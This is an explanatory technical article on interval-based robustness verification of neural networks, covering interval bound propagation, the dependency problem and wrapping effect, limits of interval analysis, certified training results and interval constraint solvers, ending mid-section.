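# Precision loss in interval-based neural network robustness verifiers, and the alternatives to layer-by-layer bounds

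## What does an interval-based robustness verifier compute?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network for every input in some region. The most studied statement is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Many trained networks are not robust. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example that a little vandalism on a stop sign can make an autonomous vehicle miss it. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because even a small region around one picture contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

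Interval-based verifiers use the method of proof that requires the least computation. They replace each input number with a range, then compute for each neuron a range guaranteed to contain every value the neuron can take. If the output range contains no forbidden values, the property holds for the whole input region. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the computed range may be wider than the true one.

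### The network and the query

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer first computes weighted sums $z = Wx + b$ from its input vector $x$, where the matrix $W$ contains the weights and the vector $b$ contains the biases, all fixed after training. A map of this form is called affine. An activation function is then applied to each entry of $z$ separately. A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input to a ReLU is called the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

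A robustness query is the question of whether any input in a given box makes the network violate a stated property of its output. A box is a product of intervals, one for each variable. For an image $x_0$ and a perturbation size $\epsilon$, the box contains every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write the property as a set $\psi$ of permitted outputs, so a proof must show that $N(X) \subseteq \psi$ for a network $N$ and an input region $X$.

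For a three-class classifier where class 0 is correct, robustness means that $y_0 - y_1 > 0$ and $y_0 - y_2 > 0$ for every input in the box. Tsao and Talbot use this example in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* to point out that each difference is a weighted sum of outputs, so a verifier can append the differences to the network as one more layer and check whether all its outputs are positive.

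Most tools negate the property and look for an input in the box that satisfies the negation. They report the result in terms borrowed from satisfiability solving. "Sat" means that such an input, called a counterexample, exists. "Unsat" means that none exists, which proves the property. The third possible answer is "unknown". The field's annual contest follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the contest's specification files define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that its file is unsatisfiable.

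A verifier is sound if it never claims a false proof, and complete if it always answers "sat" or "unsat" given enough time. The contest's scoring suggests that the field considers unsoundness much worse than incompleteness. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. One entrant, SobolBox, is unsound by design. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if the outputs it has found exclude a violation. Sampling can miss the worst input, so the tool's own description in the contest report calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

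The query is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) classifies mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound as complete, and all methods that only propagate bounds through the layers as incomplete. Plain interval verifiers are therefore incomplete. They are sound but often return "unknown".

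### Interval arithmetic and interval bound propagation

Interval arithmetic extends the ordinary operations from numbers to ranges. The result of an operation on two intervals is the set of all values that the operation can produce when each operand takes any value in its own interval. For addition and subtraction this gives

$$[l,u] + [l',u'] = [l+l',\; u+u'], \qquad [l,u] - [l',u'] = [l-u',\; u-l'].$$

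Subtracting $[l_2, u_2]$ from $[l_1, u_1]$ gives $[l_1 - u_2, u_1 - l_2]$, because the difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second is as large as possible. Multiplying $[l, u]$ by a constant $w$ gives $[wl, wu]$ if $w$ is positive and $[wu, wl]$ if it is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps $[l, u]$ to $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$.

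Interval bound propagation, or IBP, applies these rules to a network one layer at a time and computes an interval for every neuron. Suppose the vector $x$ that enters an affine layer lies between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ in every coordinate. Split the weight matrix into $W^+ = \max(W, 0)$, which keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and $W^- = \min(W, 0)$, which keeps the negative ones. The layer's bounds are then

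$$\underline{z} = W^+\underline{x} + W^-\overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{z} = W^+\overline{x} + W^-\underline{x} + b.$$

The verifier must split the weights by sign because a negative weight reverses the roles of the interval's endpoints. The sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower endpoints and inputs with negative weights are at their upper endpoints. The verifier then applies the ReLU rule and passes the resulting intervals to the next layer.

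Soundness follows by induction. The first box contains all the inputs by assumption, and if the box entering a layer contains every vector that can reach that layer, the outgoing box contains every vector that can leave it. At the end, the verifier returns "unsat" if no value in the output interval violates the property.

IBP itself rarely returns "sat", because the entire output interval would have to lie in the forbidden region. Tools therefore pair the bounds with a separate search for counterexamples. Agate, the contest entry that relies on IBP, runs a simple adversarial attack in parallel with it.

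As for cost, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put it at about two forward passes, that is, twice the work of running the network on a single input. The formulas above don't quite achieve that, since they contain four matrix products per layer. Gowal and colleagues instead describe each interval by its centre $\mu = (\overline{x}+\underline{x})/2$ and its radius $r = (\overline{x}-\underline{x})/2$. An affine layer turns these into

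$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$ are the same as before, for two products instead of four. The ReLU step needs endpoints again, and switching back and forth costs little next to the multiplications.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) works through the case where no weight is negative. $W^-$ is then zero, and IBP evaluates each layer once at the lower ends of its inputs and once at the upper ends. The resulting bounds are outputs that the network produces at two opposite corners of the input box, so the interval has no excess. This does not generally hold for ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs.

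How the verifier handles the last layer also affects how tight the bound is. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ into the last weight matrix and bound the difference in one step. This gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately and subtracting the intervals, and it takes almost no extra computation.

### Network A

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the whole procedure, and small enough to check by hand. Network A takes $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in $[-1,1]$, and computes

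$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The property to prove is $y < 2.5$. The query is whether any point of the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$ satisfies the negated property, $y \ge 2.5$.

The first layer has weight rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and no biases. Both weights in the first pre-activation, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, are positive, so its lower bound is $-1 + (-1) = -2$ and its upper bound is $1 + 1 = 2$. In the second, $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, the weight on $x_2$ is negative, so the lower bound uses the lower end of $x_1$ and the upper end of $x_2$, which gives $-1 - 1 = -2$. The upper bound is $1 - (-1) = 2$. The ReLUs turn both intervals into $[0,2]$. The output layer adds them, which gives $[0,2] + [0,2] = [0,4]$.

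| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $y$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |

The true value of $y$ never exceeds 2, which we can show by cases. If both pre-activations are positive, then $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, $y$ equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, $y = 0$. The property $y < 2.5$ is therefore true, but IBP cannot prove it because its upper bound on $y$ is 4, a value that would require both hidden neurons to equal 2 at the same input. The verifier therefore returns "unknown".

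IBP would give the same answer for the property $y < 1.5$, which is false because the input $(1, 0)$ produces $y = 2$. The interval $[0,4]$ does not distinguish the two cases. IBP proves $y < c$ for network A only when $c$ is above 4, although the statement is true for every $c$ above 2.

From here on, "precision loss" means the excess of a computed range over the true range, also called over-approximation. For network A, the computed interval has width 4 and the true range has width 2, so half of the computed width is excess. Excess width leaves true properties unproved. The term can also refer to rounding error, which arises because computers store most real numbers with a limited number of digits. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers although it runs in floating-point arithmetic. Uncontrolled rounding error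 can make an interval slightly too narrow, and a verifier that relies on that interval may produce an invalid proof. Interval solvers guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The example has no rounding error because all its numbers are small integers, which a computer stores exactly.

### Origins and present uses

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) traces IBP to a 2009 work on interval analysis by Moore and colleagues. Cousot and Cousot introduced the more general theory, abstract interpretation, in a 1977 paper on ordinary programs. It replaces exact sets of values with simpler sets that contain them. According to *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), abstract interpretation was applied to verifying larger networks in 2018, and Mirman and colleagues then made it differentiable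 so the bounds could be used in training. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that Mirman's group and Dvijotham's had already studied the core of IBP.

Gowal and colleagues added a way to train networks with IBP. Their loss function combines the usual classification loss with the same loss computed on the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the right class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Training starts with the usual loss alone and a perturbation size of zero, then slowly raises both the weight of the worst-case part and the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best verified error rate (the share of test images for which robustness remains unproved) fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. These figures came from an exact solver, not IBP, so they measure how robust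 the trained networks were more than how tight the intervals had become. But Gowal and colleagues report that training can adapt a network until its IBP bounds are tight, while the bounds for an arbitrary network can be quite weak.

In 2026, IBP is mostly used as a first step for stronger methods. α-CROWN, a verifier that bounds neurons by linear functions and tunes those functions by gradient descent, needs an interval for every neuron before it can start. In Le and colleagues' version, IBP supplies these intervals. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) run IBP, which they call "Box", before a mixed-integer solver to explain a network's predictions. Each explanation is a set of input attributes that is enough to fix the prediction, and finding it takes a series of proofs. When the intervals suffice for a proof, the solver isn't needed.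 Otherwise, they give the solver tighter bounds on the neurons and fewer binary variables to branch on. This cut the time per explanation by up to 89.26%, with the largest reductions on the larger networks.

Interval bounds also have uses that have little to do with adversarial inputs. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) puts intervals on the weights instead of the inputs and guarantees a bound on the loss for every setting of the weights within those intervals. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies IBP to networks used in place of models of physical systems, where the input intervals describe uncertain physical quantities.

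Few verifiers still use IBP as their main method. Agate combines IBP with splitting the input box, which makes the method complete. It finished last of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest, but this ranking is weak evidence against intervals because Agate was an early implementation and a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds neurons by linear functions and splits the query into cases.

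## Why do layer-by-layer interval bounds become too wide?

In network A, IBP finds the exact range of every hidden neuron, then doubles the width of the output range with a single addition. This happens because an interval gives a neuron's lowest and highest values but not the inputs that produce them. The verifier therefore has to allow for two neurons reaching their maxima at the same input, even when no such input exists.

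### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of one variable as independent, which can make the bounds too wide. This is called the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates the loss of precision with the formula $x - x$ on $[0,1]$. Its true value is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$ because it pairs the highest value of one operand with the lowest value of the other, even though both are the same $x$.

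The natural interval extension of a formula replaces every operation with its interval version. For continuous operations, it gives the exact range if each variable occurs only once. Repeated variables can make the result too wide, by an amount that depends on how the formula is written. For example, on $[0,1]$, $x - x^2$ gives $[-1,1]$ and the equivalent $x(1-x)$ gives $[0,1]$, while the true range is $[0, 1/4]$.

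A neural network uses each input variable many times. Each input usually feeds every neuron of the first layer, and later layers combine those neurons' outputs. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, 10,000 paths lead from any one input to any one output, and IBP treats the input as a separate variable on each path.

Interval bounds on a single affine layer are exact for each output taken separately. The sum $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i$ contains each $x_j$ once, so the neuron reaches its upper bound at one corner of the input box. A ReLU has only one input, so its bounds are exact too. The verifier loses precision in the next layer, when it combines neurons whose maxima lie at different corners.

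In network A, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ reaches 2 only at $(1,1)$, where $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ is 0, and $z_2$ reaches 2 only at $(1,-1)$, where $z_1$ is 0. Since $|x_1+x_2| + |x_1-x_2| = 2\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$, the possible pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ fill the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. IBP replaces this diamond with the square $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$ around it, which has twice the area. The ReLUs turn the diamond into a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the square into $[0,2]\times[0,2]$. The sum of the two coordinates is at most 2 on the triangle, but it is 4 at the square's corner $(2,2)$, which no input reaches.

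Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, work through a similar pair of neurons, each with the interval $[0,2]$, whose sum minus $\tfrac12$ feeds the next layer. Intervals give an upper bound of $\tfrac72$, which implicitly puts $x_2$ at its upper end in one neuron and at its lower end in the other. If the verifier instead carries each neuron's bound as a linear formula in the inputs, the $x_2$ terms cancel and the bound falls to $\tfrac52$. (A later section covers this remedy.)

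The excess can be very large in networks of realistic size. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compared plain intervals with such linear formulas on six public networks, using input intervals of width 0.02. On the smallest network, with three layers of 50 neurons, the average output width was 4.70 with plain intervals and 0.62 with formulas. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the averages were 1,088.51 and 1.20. Both methods enclose the true range, so on the larger network the plain intervals were on average about 900 times as wide as the true range, or more.

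### The wrapping effect

The excess also compounds with depth, through the wrapping effect. The true set of a layer's outputs is often tilted relative to the axes, and IBP wraps it in an axis-aligned box. The next layer transforms the whole box, including the empty corners, and IBP wraps the result in another box.

A rotation shows the growth most clearly, because it does not stretch the true set at all. The matrix

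$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

rotates the plane by 45 degrees. For a square with radius $\rho$ in both coordinates, the radius rule $r' = |W|\,r$ gives

$$|R|\begin{pmatrix}\rho\\ \rho\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\rho\\ \rho\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\,\rho\\ \sqrt2\,\rho\end{pmatrix}.$$

The intervals are exact so far, because a square standing on one corner is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the same square upright. If the next layer applies the inverse, $R^{-1}$, the tilted square turns back into the original one. But IBP has kept only the upright box around the tilted square. The entries of $R^{-1}$ have the same absolute values as those of $R$, so the radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ again, to $2\rho$, while the true radius is $\rho$. After ten layers that alternate $R$ and $R^{-1}$,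 the true set is back where it started, but the intervals are $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 2^5 = 32$ times too wide.

ReLUs between the layers don't necessarily change this. If the biases are large enough, every pre-activation interval is positive, so the ReLUs leave all values unchanged, and the next layer's biases can cancel the shift that the large biases added.

The first layer of network A is also a 45-degree rotation, apart from a reflection and a factor of $\sqrt2$, so enclosing its diamond-shaped output in a square is one step of wrapping. The dependency problem and the wrapping effect describe the same lost information, first in terms of a variable that recurs in a formula and then in terms of a box that replaces a tilted set. In the ten-layer example, multiplying the matrices $R^{-1}R$ before using intervals would remove all the excess. A verifier can't do this in general, because a ReLU that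 is active on only part of the box lies between the two matrices.

Wide layers can inflate intervals much more than the two-dimensional example does. For sizes such as 1,024, there are rotations or reflections whose entries all equal $\pm 1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. Each row then has absolute sum $\sqrt n$, so one such layer followed by its inverse makes the intervals $n$ times too wide. Trained weights rarely look like this, and a ReLU shortens any interval it cuts at zero, so the actual growth varies between networks. Even so, the wrapping effect leads some researchers to avoid propagating intervals through deep networks. For example, *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) uses interval arithmetic to stop a network forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones, but applies it to individual layers.

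### How the excess shrinks with the box

Smaller input boxes give tighter bounds, and the rate of improvement determines how much splitting a proof needs. Write $\|W\|_\infty$ for the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W$. The rule $r' = |W|\,r$ implies that an affine layer multiplies the largest radius by at most $\|W\|_\infty$, and a ReLU never widens an interval. For a network with $L$ layers and an input box of width $w$, this gives

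$$\text{excess width} \;\le\; \text{computed width} \;\le\; \Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_\infty\Big)\, w .$$

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this form for general activation functions, with an additional factor for their steepness. They do not specify the matrix norm, but the spectral norm would wrongly give no growth in the ten-layer example, because it measures how much a matrix can lengthen a vector and is therefore 1 for every rotation. The row-sum norm is $\sqrt2$ for each layer, which gives the correct factor of 32.

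The excess of the natural interval extension therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box, and usually no faster. In Network A, when $x_1$ ranges over $[-1,1]$ and $x_2$ over a slice $[a, a+w]$, the upper bounds on the two neurons are $1+a+w$ and $1-a$, which add up to $2+w$. The true maximum on the slice is 2, so the excess is exactly $w$. Without slicing, $w = 2$ and the bound is 4. Two slices reduce the bound to 3 and four reduce it to 2.5, which just fails to prove $y < 2.5$. Eight slices prove it with a bound of 2.25.

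Slicing $x_1$ instead does not tighten the overall bound, because the slice that contains $x_1 = 1$ still has a bound of 4, however thin it is. The choice of variable can therefore matter more than the number of slices.

IBP's bounds can also be too wide when every ReLU is known to be active. On the box $[0.5, 1]\times[-0.25, 0.25]$, both neurons of network A are always positive, so $y = 2x_1$ and the true range is $[1,2]$. IBP still computes $[0.25, 1.25]$ for each neuron and $[0.5, 2.5]$ for the output. Interval forms that use derivatives can make the excess shrink with the square of the input box's width, as the section on interval Newton explains.

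For a network with $n$ inputs, halving every input interval halves the bound on the excess but produces $2^n$ boxes. Xiang and colleagues reduce the number by splitting only boxes whose output interval overlaps the forbidden region. On a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, their method needed 4,095 boxes and 21.45 seconds, compared with 111,556 boxes and 294.37 seconds for an earlier method that used a uniform grid. They also proved a handwritten digit robust to changes in a patch of nine pixels after 512 bisections. Halving each of the nine pixel intervals once would also give $2^9 = 512$ boxes, but doing so for all 400 pixels in the image would give $2^{400}$.

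### What no network can make intervals prove

The excess depends on the weights, but for some tasks there is no network on which intervals work perfectly. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* for a task with only three points on a line.

Interval bounds cannot prove the robustness of one small network, even though it is robust. The network has one input. Propagating the intervals $[-3,-1]$, $[-1,1]$ and $[1,3]$ through it produces boxes that overlap after the second affine layer, although the true sets do not. The final interval is $[-1,1]$ for all three inputs, so the bounds don't determine the sign of the output, which decides the class.

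An even simpler network makes it possible to follow the general argument by hand. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|,$$

which is negative at $-2$, positive at $0$ and negative at $2$. The answer at each of these points is robust to every change smaller than 1. On $[-a,a]$ with $a<1$, the true range is $[1-a,\,1]$, but IBP computes $[1-2a,\,1]$, because it lets both ReLUs equal $a$ at once. Intervals therefore prove robustness at 0 only for changes smaller than $\tfrac12$.

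The main theorem links this failure to non-invertibility, meaning that different inputs give the same output. Suppose a ReLU network maps every point of some closed, bounded set of inputs to the same value $v$, and let $H$ be the smallest box around that set. Mirman and colleagues prove that the IBP output contains $v$ for some smaller box that lies strictly inside $H$ in every dimension where $H$ has width, even if the network never outputs $v$ in that smaller box.

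For $f(x) = 1-|x|$, the inputs $-1$ and $1$ both give the output 0, with hidden values $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ of these hidden values also gives 0, because the output layer only uses the sum of the two coordinates. No input produces this midpoint, but it is a corner of the hidden box $[0,\tfrac12]\times[0,\tfrac12]$ that IBP computes for the input interval $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$. The output interval therefore contains 0, although $f$ is at least $\tfrac12$ on the whole input interval. The general proof applies the same midpoint argument to each addition in the network and uses a further lemma to carry the result back through the earlier layers.

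No ReLU network can classify $-2$, $0$ and $2$ as negative, positive and negative in a way that IBP can prove for every radius below 1. Suppose one did. Its output would be positive on $(-1,1)$ and negative just outside it, so by continuity it would be 0 at $-1$ and $1$. By the theorem, some interval strictly between $-1$ and $1$ would then have an IBP output that contains 0. That interval lies inside $[-r,r]$ for some $r<1$. Enlarging an input interval never shrinks its IBP output, so the output for $[-r,r]$ also contains 0 and the proof fails at radius $r$. More layers, residual connections or different weights do not help. The theorem extends to other activation functions that never decrease, but not to all activation functions. For example, with an activation that computes $|x|$ in one step, IBP would give the exact range for $1-|x|$.

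Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and a fixed radius $\alpha \le 1$, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil + 5$ or more points. For $\alpha = 0.5$, nine points are too many. Mirman and colleagues also construct single-layer networks that classify any such data robustly for all radii below 1, so the limit comes from the interval analysis, not the network's capacity.

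### Why intervals can still approximate any function

Two years earlier, the same three researchers had proved what looks like the opposite. Baader and colleagues show that for every continuous function $g$ on a closed, bounded region and every $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network $n$ whose IBP output is nearly exact on every box $B$ in the region. If $[l,u]$ is the true range of $g$ on $B$, then

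$$[l+\delta,\; u-\delta] \subseteq n^{\sharp}(B) \subseteq [l-\delta,\; u+\delta],$$

where $n^{\sharp}(B)$ is the IBP output.

The construction cuts $g$ into thin horizontal slices and represents each slice by a sum of "bumps", small networks that equal 1 on a block of grid cells and fall to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. A clipping step then limits both the actual output for each slice and its computed interval bounds to the slice's height. IBP's error on one slice therefore cannot exceed that height, and only four slices can contribute errors for any given box.

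The slack $\delta$ reconciles the two results. For any fixed radius $r<1$, such as 0.5 or 0.99, a continuous function can equal 1 on $[-r,r]$ and $-1$ within $r$ of the outer points, with straight lines in between. If a network approximates this function with $\delta = \tfrac12$, intervals can prove all three points robust at radius $r$. The impossibility result concerns one network that must work for all radii below 1. The output of such a network must cross zero exactly at $-1$ and $1$, so its true margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1 and eventually falls below any fixed positive slack.

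Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorems help to explain why provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. This seems too strong for networks with several hidden layers, because benchmarks fix one radius, and a suitable network exists at a fixed radius with some margin left. Finding that network may still be hard. The grid in Baader and colleagues' construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they offer no training method. Mirman and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Wang, Albarghouthi and others that it is NP-hard to translate an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse.

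### Training for tight intervals

In practice, people look for networks with tight intervals by training with IBP bounds in the loss, as Gowal and colleagues did in 2018. Robustness against attacks is not enough to make the intervals tight. Szász and Bánhelyi tested three networks of the same size, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs as training examples. Adversarial training cut the average output width under linear formulas from 0.08 to 0.02 and 0.01. With plain intervals, the widths were 35.15 after ordinary training and 96.23 and 29.60 after adversarial training.

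Recent methods combine the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss on attacked inputs and the worst-case loss from IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the first loss with one that trains the network to reproduce the predictions of an adversarially trained "teacher" network on attacked inputs. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the older methods with an automated search over their settings. The table combines results from both papers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which a verifier proves the correct answer robust.

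| Data and perturbation size | Training | Accuracy without perturbation (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 88.67 | about 0 |
| | IBP, retuned | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 73.55 | about 0 |
| | IBP, retuned | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.18 | 35.27 |
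| | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 46.78 | about 0 |
| | IBP, retuned | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 |

The verifier can prove robustness on a far larger share of images for AD-CERT than for its teachers, though the teachers' zeros rest on only ten images each, none of which the verifier could prove within 1,000 seconds. AD-CERT is less accurate on ordinary images, losing 9.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 relative to its teacher at the smaller perturbation and 19.86 at the larger one. Both works used α,β-CROWN as the verifier, so the certified figures reflect what a much stronger method than IBP can prove about these networks.

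Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved little since 2018 at the larger perturbation, 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' best network reached 32.04% that year, and the best figure in the table is less than four points higher. Plain IBP, once retuned, is within half a point of the newest method. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP is about 2.5 points ahead of Melis and colleagues' method, although they claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on all their benchmarks. Small differences mean little because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test images. When they used separate validation images on CIFAR-10, the results were nearly always worse.

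Melis and colleagues report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse networks than training with interval bound propagation (IBP), even though linear relaxations enclose the true outputs more closely. They cite Jovanović and co-workers' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. IBP is thus more useful for training a network than for verifying one that already exists. Kaulen and colleagues want certified training to aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of gaining a few more proofs through long time limits. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which settings performed best.

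## How do interval constraint solvers shrink a box?

Training changes a network so that intervals describe it better, but for an existing network the alternative is to use intervals differently. Interval constraint solvers, which solve nonlinear equations, use the same interval arithmetic as IBP and have the same dependency problem. They start by supposing that a counterexample exists, rather than by bounding the output as IBP does. They then work out where in the box the counterexample would have to lie and discard the rest. If nothing remains, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

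### The network as a system of constraints

Tsao and Talbot write a robustness query as a list of constraints on real variables, which represent the values at every layer, including the input. An affine layer contributes the equations $x_{\ell+1} = W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$, and a ReLU layer contributes $x_{\ell+1} = \max(0, x_\ell)$, one equation per neuron. The input variables must lie in the input box, and the output variables must satisfy the negated property. For a classifier, a solver can treat each wrong class as a separate query.

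For network A and the property $y < 2.5$, the system is

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2,\quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,\quad h_1 = \max(0,z_1),\quad h_2 = \max(0,z_2),\quad y = h_1 + h_2,\quad y \ge 2.5,$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$. A solution is a counterexample together with the values of all the neurons at that input. If the system has no solution, the answer to the query is "unsat".

Mixed-integer solvers need a binary variable for each ReLU to record whether the neuron is active. Tsao and Talbot's encoding has no binary variables because an interval solver can handle the ReLU's maximum directly. The encoding includes other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, in the same way.

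A solver can also use an equation to bound any variable in it. IBP uses $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ only to bound $z_1$ from the inputs, but the same equation limits $x_1$ once we have bounds on $z_1$ and $x_2$.

### Contractors and hull consistency

A contractor is an operator that shrinks a box without discarding any solution of a constraint. If $X$ is the set of solutions and $C$ the operator, Jaulin, in *A contractor which is minimal for narrow boxes*, states the two requirements as

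$$C([x]) \subseteq [x], \qquad [x] \cap X \subseteq C([x]).$$

A contractor is an operator that can only remove points from a box $[x]$ and must keep every solution in it. It is minimal if it returns the smallest box containing all the solutions in $[x]$. Since contractors keep every solution, a solver can apply any number of them in any order, and an empty box at any stage proves that the starting box contains no solution.

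For a difference of two variables, the contractor only needs addition and subtraction. In *On feasibility based bounds tightening*, Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues (2012) take $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ with both variables in $[0,2]$. Since $x_1 = 1 + x_2$, $x_1$ must lie in $[1,3]$, and the overlap with its old interval is $[1,2]$. Since $x_2 = x_1 - 1$, the interval for $x_2$ then shrinks to $[0,1]$, so both intervals are halved without any search.

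A box is hull consistent when no single constraint can shrink any variable's interval further. Each endpoint then belongs to some solution of each constraint taken alone, but those solutions may differ between constraints. *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation* (Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with $x + y = 1$ and $x = y$ on $[0,1]$. The endpoint $x = 0$ satisfies the first equation with $y = 1$ and the second with $y = 0$, so neither equation removes it. The only real solution is $x = y = \tfrac12$, and there is no solution over the integers, which the paper studies. A solver that only makes constraints consistent one at a time can therefore stop at a large box that contains no solution.

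### Forward-backward propagation

The standard way to work towards hull consistency is forward-backward propagation, or HC4, introduced in *Revising Hull and Box Consistency* (Benhamou, Goualard and colleagues, 1999). It treats a formula as a tree with the variables at the leaves and one operation at each inner node. The forward sweep computes an interval for every node, from the leaves up to the root. At the root, the solver intersects the computed interval with the values the constraint allows. The backward sweep then goes down the tree, solving each operation for each of its arguments and intersecting the result with the argument's existing interval. When a variable's interval shrinks, the solver repeats the procedure for all constraints that contain this variable.

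A neural network needs only two backward rules. For an affine equation $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$, write $Z$ and $X_j$ for the current intervals of $z$ and $x_j$. The rule for each $x_j$ with a nonzero weight is

$$X_j \;\leftarrow\; X_j \cap \frac{1}{w_j}\Big(Z - b - \sum_{k \ne j} w_k X_k\Big).$$

For a ReLU $h = \max(0, z)$ with $h$ in $[l_h, u_h]$ and $z$ in $[l_z, u_z]$, the rule depends on whether $h$ can be zero:

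$$[l_z, u_z] \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} [\max(l_z, l_h),\; \min(u_z, u_h)] & \text{if } l_h > 0,\\ [l_z,\; \min(u_z, u_h)] & \text{if } l_h = 0.\end{cases}$$

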